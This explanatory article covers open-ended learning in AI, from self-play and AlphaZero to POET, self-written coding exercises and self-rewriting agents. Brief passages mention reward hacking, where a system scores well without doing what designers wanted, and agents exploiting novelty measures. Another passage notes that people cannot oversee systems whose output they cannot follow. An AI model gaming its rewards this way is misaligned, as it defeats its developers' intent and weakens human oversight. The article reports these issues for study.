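# Open-ended learning and non-human intelligence: what AI might become without human benchmarks

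## What does it mean to train an AI without human benchmarks?

Open-ended learning is a line of AI research that aims to build systems that keep finding new problems and solutions, even after mastering a task someone set them. In most AI development, engineers train a program to reproduce patterns in what people have written, drawn or played, ask people to rate the results, and check progress with tests that people wrote. Such tests are human benchmarks, as are scores that people set and human performance when it is used as a standard. Some researchers think that a system that sets its own problems and learns from the results of its actions could acquire abilities that nobody would have thought to ask for.

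Two of the best-known advocates are David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that AI had nearly exhausted what it could learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that the data cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has found yet. Both men have since started companies. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It hopes to use the methods behind DeepMind's game players to build superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left John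 Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

### How these systems learn

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gave the name "foundation model" to any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots. These models first train by predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. What a model learns this way, including grammar, facts, computer code and habits of argument, comes mostly from human writing. A second stage, post-training, shapes the model for use. Capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

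Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it with the example of a child who learns to ride a bicycle by trying, falling and adjusting, without being given a mathematical model of balance. The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At step t the agent observes a state S<sub>t</sub> and chooses an action A<sub>t</sub>, and the environment returns a reward R<sub>t+1</sub> and a new state S<sub>t+1</sub>. Training favors the behavior that collects the most reward over the long run, which can mean accepting a loss now, as when a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate.

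Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. The opposition therefore improves along with the learner. DeepMind's AlphaZero is the cleanest example, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out how it works. It starts from a neural network with random parameters, so its first games are nonsense. For any position the network gives a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move the program runs a search, simulating 800 continuations with the network as guide, and comes out with a better-informed set of move probabilities, **π**. At the end of the game the rules supply the result z: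 −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to shrink the quantity

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalizes wrong forecasts. The term in **π** and **p** pulls the network's immediate choice of move toward the one the search arrived at, and the remaining term keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network a better target. That target is the output of the program's own search, rather than a master's move as in a program that learns from master games.

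### Four things that people supply

"Without human benchmarks" runs together four kinds of human input, and a system can lack one while depending heavily on another.

The most obvious human benchmark is human data to learn from. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none, and it first learned by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, then improved it through self-play. The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating one, but the imitating network worked better as a source of candidate moves in AlphaGo's search. The team guessed that this was because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while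 reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. If so, human data can contribute variety as well as skill.

People can also supply the reward by judging what the system does. The method that turned language models into usable assistants relies on such judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they made InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the system to copy and then ranked the system's own answers from best to worst. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the system to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The team acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers.

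Silver and Sutton object that human raters approve or reject an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so a strategy that the raters underrate never earns a reward. They want grounded rewards, which come from what happens in the environment. People can provide these rewards too, because they are part of the environment. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good provides a grounded reward, while an expert who scores the recipe on paper is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that human interaction is part of that experience.

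People can also choose the task, as they did when they built AlphaGo to play Go. A system can do without human examples and ratings and still work only on problems that people picked for it.

The last input is human performance, used as the measure of success. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "superintelligence" is also defined by comparison with people. Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025) suggests that machine intelligence looks uneven beside ours only because "we've set ourselves as the standard". Such comparisons need not affect training. AlphaZero would have learned the same chess if nobody had compared it with a person. But they do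 influence which systems people build and when the builders decide they have succeeded.

The table below compares five systems on the four inputs. Two of the systems are new here. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Tierra, by Thomas Ray, is an artificial-life simulation in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

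| System | Human data | Human judgments as reward | Tasks chosen by people | Human performance as yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes: expert games | No: win or loss | Yes: Go | Yes: human ranks and a champion |
| AlphaZero | No | No: win, draw or loss | Yes: chess, shogi, Go | In part: its opponents were programs, but its makers called it "superhuman" |
| InstructGPT | Yes: text and written demonstrations | Yes: rankings | Yes: prompts from users and contractors | In part: people judged, but the rival was another model |
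| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes: web pages and e-books | No: automatic checks | Yes: mostly exam, contest and coding problems | Yes: average score of human contestants |
| Tierra | No | No | No set task | No: the comparison is with nature |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero needs a closer look, because its training is easy to mistake for learning from nothing. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave it no worked solutions to copy at this stage. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each was correct and properly laid out. Each answer's reward r was then compared with the rest of its group:

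A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and all are formatted properly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

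But if all 16 answers are equally wrong, the model can't learn from comparing them. The method works only when the model already gets some answers right, and that ability came from its first stage of training, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guo and colleagues credit the large amount of mathematics and code in that text with enabling the model to produce plausible answers, which reinforcement learning could then sort. The model therefore still relied heavily on human data, even though the reward no longer depended on human judgment.

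DeepSeek also put some of the human input back. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company added thousands of examples in a conversational, human style and a reward for keeping to one language. Its tests showed that the language reward slightly lowered performance.

### The choices that remain

All five systems involved human decisions. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, the step between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, as learning "without human data, guidance or domain knowledge beyond game rules", but the rules are a large exception. Silver, Hubert and colleagues list what people still supplied to AlphaZero. They matched the network to the grid of the board and gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used both to simulate play and to encode details such as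 castling. They also scaled random exploration to the typical number of legal moves and cut off overlong games (as draws, in chess and shogi). None of this is advice on how to play well, but the rules gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator, which allowed it to play 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. No comparable rules exist for medicine or for running a company. Silver and Sutton concede that the systems of that period never moved from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world.

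Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using fixed rules to check its answers. They avoided using a neural network as the judge because they had found that one was open to reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Fixed rules work only when a program can check the answer, so the team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions.

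Tierra and similar systems come closest to training an AI literally without human benchmarks, but even they depend on basic human decisions. Someone writes the physics of the world and decides what it takes to reproduce. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley made this explicit in 2014, when they proposed conditions that an open-ended evolving world would have to meet. One is that every individual, including the first, must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before it can reproduce. A person picks that criterion, which determines what survives without setting a goal for evolution.

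### Where the idea came from

Artificial-life researchers wanted programs that would keep inventing, as evolution on Earth has for billions of years. Algorithms modelled on evolution tend to settle on one solution, or run out of new ones, within days. Worlds such as Tierra, Avida and Polyworld were attempts to set off an explosion of complexity without setting a problem to solve. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed statistics to measure whether one had happened, and a world called Geb later passed the hardest version of his test. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) recall in *Open-endedness* that this satisfied hardly anyone, because the creatures in such worlds learned to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest followed. They called on computer scientists to treat open-endedness as a grand challenge on the scale of AI itself, and possibly a path to AI, since evolution has already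 produced intelligence once. They acknowledged that no existing algorithm showed even a hint of nature's inventiveness.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "open-ended", as applied to intelligent machines, to a 1969 text by an author named Reader. Reader argued that a human mind can master an endless range of tasks, so nobody could prove a machine intelligent by comparing its performance with a person's, task by task. By 2022, more than 200 machine-learning papers a year were using the term, but very few defined it.

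Removing human input from training raises three questions. Could a system that learns with little human data and no human judge develop abilities that people cannot conceive of? Would those abilities amount to greater intelligence or only a different kind, given that we usually rank minds by comparing them with our own? And since human raters can catch bad ideas even though they may overlook good ones, could people still understand, judge and correct a system that had learned without them?

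## When is a system open-ended, and in whose eyes?

To find out whether a machine keeps inventing, researchers need a test that separates invention from variety. Television static, for example, never shows the same picture twice, but nobody would call it inventive. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They wanted to make precise Lisa Soros's remark that people who watch an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

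### Novel and learnable

In their setup, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be strategies, programs, proofs or designs. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how far off the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

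**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

**Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, there would always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the more artifacts the observer has seen, the better it can predict any given later one.

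Suppose the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.5(T − t), so that it depends only on how far ahead the observer is trying to see:

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 2 | Loss on artifact 3 | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| t = 2 | – | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| t = 3 | – | – | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| t = 4 | – | – | – | 1.0 |

The system is novel because the numbers rise along each row, and learnable because they fall down each column. The number for the next artifact is always 1.0, so the observer keeps learning but never catches up.

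The definition sets no minimum for how much harder to predict the later artifacts must be, so a system can qualify with very small increases in loss. For example, a loss of 1 − 1/(T − t + 1) would also meet both conditions, although it never reaches 1 and its increases soon become tiny.

Static isn't open-ended because it isn't novel. An observer can gradually learn that every pattern of dots is equally likely, but not which pattern will come next. The loss might be 1 + 1/t, which falls toward 1 as the observer gains experience. Static is therefore learnable, because the loss falls down each column. But the loss stays the same along each row, because a frame from next year is no harder to predict than the next frame.

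Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a channel unrelated to any before it, and each channel counts as one artifact. The viewer may stay surprised, but watching four channels doesn't help them predict the fifth any better than watching one would. The loss doesn't fall as we read down the columns, so the sequence isn't learnable.

*TerraLingua* (2026) illustrates why novelty alone is a poor guide to open-endedness. In its experiment, language-model agents lived in a simulated world and left artifacts for one another. The version of the world with the most complex artifacts scored 0.73 for complexity. Two other versions had higher rates of novelty, but their artifacts scored only 0.63 and 0.60. Agents in the first version built on what others had made, while much of the extra novelty in the other two was noise.

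Hughes and colleagues use the static example to argue that the foundation models of 2024 were not open-ended. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot endlessly surprise an observer who has learned to model the same data. The argument does not show what happens when a model keeps training on the results of its own attempts. Hughes and colleagues regard adding that kind of open-ended process to foundation models as a path to superintelligence.

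### Three observers of the same aircraft

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse might find each design new, but it cannot learn the principles behind them. An aerospace engineering student finds the designs new and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien that already knows far more about flight can understand every design but is surprised by none. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student.

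Go is a more realistic example. Suppose an oracle knows the perfect strategy and judges each version of AlphaZero by how often it would win against that strategy. No version would be novel to the oracle. An expert player can find AlphaZero's play surprising and learn from it for much longer than an average player can.

Whether a system seems open-ended depends on the observer's position as well as their skill. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) discusses an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a short, fixed program uses pseudorandom numbers to compute each state of a world from the previous one. The states may look new forever to an observer inside that world, but someone outside who had the code could calculate them all in advance.

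The loss also determines what the observer finds interesting. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The student may ignore the font and study a new method closely, so only the method counts toward the loss. But observers must choose their loss before they know anything about the system. Otherwise the student could leave the papers unread, invent a separate line of research, and credit the laboratory with the results.

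### Time and memory

The formulas cover every future artifact, but no observer can watch forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for a time horizon, τ, and call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions until then. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, has a horizon of about a month of training, after which its novelty began to level off. POET, which evolves terrains together with the agents that cross them, must also level off once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

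Sometimes a system stops being open-ended because of the observer's limits. When someone reads harder and harder articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, each article at first helps with later ones. Eventually the reader starts to forget, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. More reading no longer guarantees better predictions, so learnability fails. If the reader sticks to a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails instead, because they can read and understand every article on it.

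People get around some of these limits by compressing what they know, as when a student understands a general law and doesn't have to memorize every case. Hughes and colleagues offer a second version of their definition based on compression. Novelty means that later artifacts take more bits to describe, given what the observer knows at a fixed time. Learnability means that knowing more of the history shortens the description of any given artifact. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

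Their original learnability condition is also very strict, since a single unhelpful artifact violates it. They suggest a looser version that allows a small probability that extra experience won't help. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the original definition to analyze risks, but places many current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. A continuum seems more practical for describing real systems than a test they can fail because of one unhelpful artifact.

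### Rival definitions

Artificial-life researchers have tried for decades to define open-ended evolution. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, collected several attempts. One requires that the possible types of individual far outnumber the individuals alive, and another that complexity can increase indefinitely. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, reported considerable agreement that open-ended evolution keeps generating adaptive novelty and growing in complexity. Researchers agree less about what causes this, and Soros and colleagues found no standard way to measure it.

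Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, concentrated on the causes. They proposed four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet the minimal criterion mentioned earlier before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to grow and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
2. New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
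3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world, because no designer could foresee all the opportunities that evolution will create.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

To test the idea, Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria, where a creature can reproduce only after finding a spot that matches its own colors. Successful creatures settle there, and their colors give later creatures new places to match. When the world failed to meet one of the four conditions, evolution stagnated. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* that evolution also stagnated when the criterion for reproducing was too strict or completely relaxed.

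These conditions can help someone design an evolving world or work out why one has stalled. They can't be used to confirm that a world is open-ended, because Soros and Stanley left open whether meeting all four is enough. The definition from Hughes and colleagues also applies to systems that don't evolve. It can be used to judge whether what a system produces is open-ended, but it doesn't explain how to build such a system.

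Sigaud and colleagues also define open-endedness relative to an observer, but they require only novelty. In their definition, a process is open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things. A program that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on would qualify if the observer considered each goal new. It would fail the test of Hughes and colleagues, because an observer who has learned the rule can predict every later goal.

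Sigaud and colleagues recognize this problem, and suggest using more demanding observers or requiring new kinds of goals as well as new goals. Since nobody can wait forever to check the result, they also suggest plotting how many new goals an agent has found over time. If the curve keeps rising, even slowly, they would extrapolate that the agent is open-ended, but if it levels off, the agent is not.

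A system could meet either of these observer-based definitions without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection and propose a definition that needs no outside observer. They ask how much an agent must know about its environment to earn an average reward of at least ρ:

B<sub>ρ</sub> = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ

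Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's action. I(θ; A) is how much information the action carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards that require more and more information, with the average amount required growing in proportion to time.

A row of eight slot machines isn't open-ended, because specifying which machine to choose takes at most three bits, however long the agent plays. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden payoff. Most lose money and only about one in six makes any, so the agent has to learn which ones to turn on. It can keep improving if it gradually considers more switches, but if it considers only the first 100, it can never use more than 100 bits of information.

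So far, this definition covers only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and its choices do not change the situation it faces. The definition also depends on a reward, which a person has to choose in most systems.

Others doubt that any measure will keep working. Stepney and Hickinbotham, in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024), argue that an open-ended system will eventually outgrow the model that researchers use to describe it, along with any measure based on that model. They would rather study the mechanisms. Hughes and colleagues think an outside observer makes measurement possible, and an observer who keeps learning can keep tracking a system as it produces unfamiliar things. But the observer has to fix the loss in advance, so a system could start producing novelty that the loss doesn't measure.

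### People as the measure

If the observers are people, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on what humans can predict and learn. This brings back a human benchmark, even though the definition is meant to cover systems that surpass human abilities.

Like other human standards, this one need not affect training. But human judgment does affect training if developers build in a substitute for the observer, which Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer. *OMNI* (2023) does this by using foundation models trained on human text to judge what people would find interesting. It does so because agents tend to exploit fixed measures of novelty, for example by producing many solutions that look different but are all trivial.

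Hughes and colleagues allow any kind of observer, partly so that the definition can cover biological evolution and systems beyond human ability. They still give people priority because they want artifacts that are valuable to people and society, and because aiming for these greatly narrows the search. Their third reason is safety, since a superintelligent system with a better memory than ours might consider itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow it.

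They also answer the charge of subjectivity. Once researchers choose an observer, they can measure how well that observer predicts the system. Different observers might even come to agree if their predictions all approached those of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation and favors simple ones. But no computer can carry out that method exactly. It also has none of the limits on memory and time that make a mouse's judgment differ from a student's, so it offers little help in deciding whether a system is open-ended for people.

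By this definition, a system can keep inventing and still stop being open-ended for us. Hughes and colleagues think this happens when an average Go player follows AlphaZero's training. Eventually its play becomes so unusual that the player can't work out how to learn from it, even though the program is still improving. They add that people can't give informed oversight to a system whose artifacts they can't understand.

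If people stop learning from a system, it may have stopped producing anything new, or they may no longer be able to follow it. A more capable observer could help to tell which. If an expert still learns from AlphaZero's games after the average player has stopped, the average player can no longer follow them. When even experts can't follow, the more capable observer would have to be another machine, and people would need a reason to trust its judgment.

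## How can a machine set its own problems?

A system that keeps inventing needs another problem whenever it masters the last one, and people can't supply new problems forever. Researchers have tried letting the machine look for behavior unlike anything it has produced before, alter its surroundings as its skills grow, write exercises for itself, or rewrite its own code.

### Rewarding whatever is new

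Most learning programs earn rewards for getting closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took the goal out of the reward altogether. Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of programs and rewards each one for behaving differently from the rest. A program x gets the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(x, μ<sub>k</sub>)]

Here μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are the k behaviors most like that of x, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviors, and dist measures how far apart two behaviors are. The score is the average distance to these nearest neighbors. On each round the algorithm runs the new programs, scores them, and lets the highest scorers reproduce with small random changes. Any program that scores above a threshold also goes into the archive, so later programs that repeat its behavior score low.

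Lehman and Stanley tried this on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behavior as the place where it finished, and the distance between two behaviors as the squared distance between those places. If k is 3 and the nearest earlier finishing points are 1, 2 and 3 units away, the robot scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops in a corner where many earlier robots finished scores almost nothing, even if the corner is right beside the goal.

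They then ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a reward for finishing close to the goal, and again with random rewards. In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal. Rewarding closeness worked in 3 runs and random rewards in 4. The maze had dead ends that led toward the goal, and robots rewarded for closeness got stuck in them because the way out took them farther from it. On the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded every time, but rewarding closeness took about three times as many attempts.

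Lehman and Stanley explain the result with stepping stones, intermediate results that make a later one reachable, often without resembling it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get free, you must first push your fingers further in, and a reward for pulling them apart would never lead you to push. Woolley (2012) made the same point using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images by choosing the ones they like. When a picture that visitors had found by chance became the target, the algorithm that had produced it could fail to find it again.

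A search for novelty eventually runs out of simple behaviors and has to find more complex ones. A walking robot can fall over in only a few different ways, and after that it has to stay upright to do anything new. This works only if the surroundings limit what is possible. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could count as novel just by heading into the empty space outside in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking in 2, a difference that could be chance.

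The walls had provided some of the guidance that a goal usually provides. Novelty search needs no human data, ratings or reward for progress, but a person still builds the maze and decides which differences in behavior count. In one variation, the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Robots in opposite corners could then count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

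### Changing the problem as well

A fixed maze eventually runs out of new places to reach. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the environment evolve too. Their system, POET, begins with a flat obstacle course and a two-legged walker that moves at random. It builds up a list of as many as 20 courses, each with its own walker, by repeating a cycle:

1. When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, which usually means it can reach the end, POET can copy the course and randomly alter the obstacles. Gaps may become wider, stumps taller or the ground rougher.
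2. POET tries a walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. A lower score suggests that the course is too hard for now, and a higher one that it is too easy. The most novel courses get priority, and the oldest drop off the list when it is full.
3. Every walker practices on its own course.
4. At intervals, POET tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

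The last step produced a good example of a stepping stone. On one flat course, a walker had learned to shuffle without fully standing. At round 400, POET made a version of the course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker there. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred more rounds it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it beat the shuffling one. With equal training, the upright gait reached a score of 349 and the shuffle 309. When the researchers turned transfers off and left the original walker to practice on flat ground for 3,000 rounds, its gait barely changed.

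Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had solved. On three of these courses, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well below the 230 that counted as success. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Training on a sequence of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target worked better, but still fell short on the harder targets. POET itself solved no courses in the most difficult category when transfers were switched off.

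These comparisons favor POET in one respect, since the targets were courses it had already happened to solve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. It does remove the need for a person to plan the order of the lessons. People still wrote the reward for walking, set the limits of 50 and 300, and listed the kinds of obstacle. POET can vary those obstacles, for example by widening a gap, but it can't add new kinds.

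### Finding the right difficulty

POET creates an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that the training process itself generates and adjusts to the learner. But its limits of 50 and 300 mean nothing outside that one walking game. Researchers wanted a measure of useful difficulty that would apply to any task, and many settled on regret. In their setup, a "teacher" program chooses levels for a "student" program. *TRACED* (2025) gives the definition:

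Regret<sub>θ</sub>(π) = U<sub>θ</sub>(π\*) − U<sub>θ</sub>(π)

U<sub>θ</sub> is the expected reward on level θ, π is the student's way of playing, and π\* is the best possible way. If a student averages 30 points on a level where 100 are possible, its regret is 70. Regret is zero when the student has mastered the level, and also when the level is impossible, because even the best player would fail. A teacher that looks for high regret therefore avoids both trivial and hopeless levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) explains that, in theory, this contest should settle with a student whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

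Nobody knows the best possible play in a complex environment, so programs have to estimate it. A method called PAIRED trains a second student and uses the gap between the two students' performance. Other methods use the errors in the student's predictions of its reward. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the estimates used in practice and found that they tracked the student's success rate, not its regret. As a result, students spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The researchers got better results by directly choosing levels the student sometimes solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same idea, scoring a level as p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. The score peaks at 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time.

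DeepMind's AdA shows what an automatic curriculum can achieve with a very large supply of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines a game, a physical world and any other players, as in the first XLand, which *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced. XLand 2.0 adds rules about how the world behaves, which can be hidden from the agent so that it has to experiment. The agent gets several tries at a task. The world resets between tries but the agent's memory does not, so it can learn a hidden rule in one try and use it in the next.

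Hughes and colleagues put the number of possible task variants at 25 billion. AdA plateaued after about a month, which suggests that even this many tasks can offer too little new to learn if they all recombine the same parts. With the curriculum, people no longer had to choose the next task, but they still designed the parts and decided what counted as success.

### Exercises that a model writes for itself

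Computer code offers a much wider choice of tasks, because it can express any computation. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own programming exercises and then solves them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and the programming language Python runs them to get the output. The same model then sees only part of the exercise and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks the answer. The researchers supplied only one exercise, a program that returns whatever it receives.

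The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver try each exercise several times and works out its success rate, r̄:

r<sub>propose</sub> = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

An exercise that the solver never gets right earns the proposer nothing, and neither does one it always gets right. If the solver succeeds half the time, the proposer gets 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say this favors moderate difficulty, but the formula actually pays most for exercises that the solver can only just manage. The difference is clear beside the p(1 − p) score:

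| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero's reward to the proposer | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The team began with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a language model already trained on code. After the model trained on its own exercises, its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although its exercises involved only code.

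Zhao and colleagues removed human data only from the last stage of training, as was done for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but they removed the questions as well as the worked solutions. They kept the pretrained model, the Python checker and three types of exercise that they had designed. The gains depended a lot on the starting model. Among the Qwen coding models, the smallest gained 5.7 points and the largest 13.2, while a Llama model gained only 3.2.

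A later paper, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), reports that in this kind of self-play the quality of self-made problems declines during training, and the solver's progress then stalls. Self-play also depends on the check that screens proposed exercises before the solver trains on them. When *Survive or Collapse* (2026) switched off this check, training collapsed and did not recover with any of the rewards tested.

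Ordinary language has no equivalent of Python for checking answers, and failures there can be harder to notice. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that proposers soon stopped producing useful variety, and that standard measures of diversity did not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls one version of this problem the "Diversity Illusion", in which questions look different but require the same reasoning. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), proposers tend to favor tidy, familiar tasks like those in their pretraining data and to neglect rarer material such as subtle metaphors. A model that writes all its own exercises can therefore still stay close to what people have already written.

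### Programs that rewrite themselves

A system can also take its own design as the problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would rewrite any part of its code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

The system starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that tells it how to work and gives it tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. A reasoning model reads the record of a task that the agent failed and proposes a general improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code, leaving the language model unchanged, and the system tests the new version on a coding benchmark. Every version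 that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench, which tests fixes to real software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made some of the same changes, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or trying several solutions and choosing the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A greedy version of the search reached only 39.7%, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

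Newer systems change how agents choose and learn from their ancestors. The Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another line of descent, before it edits itself. They ran both systems with the same model and the same number of tests:

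| System | Language model during self-editing | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | Polyglot, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
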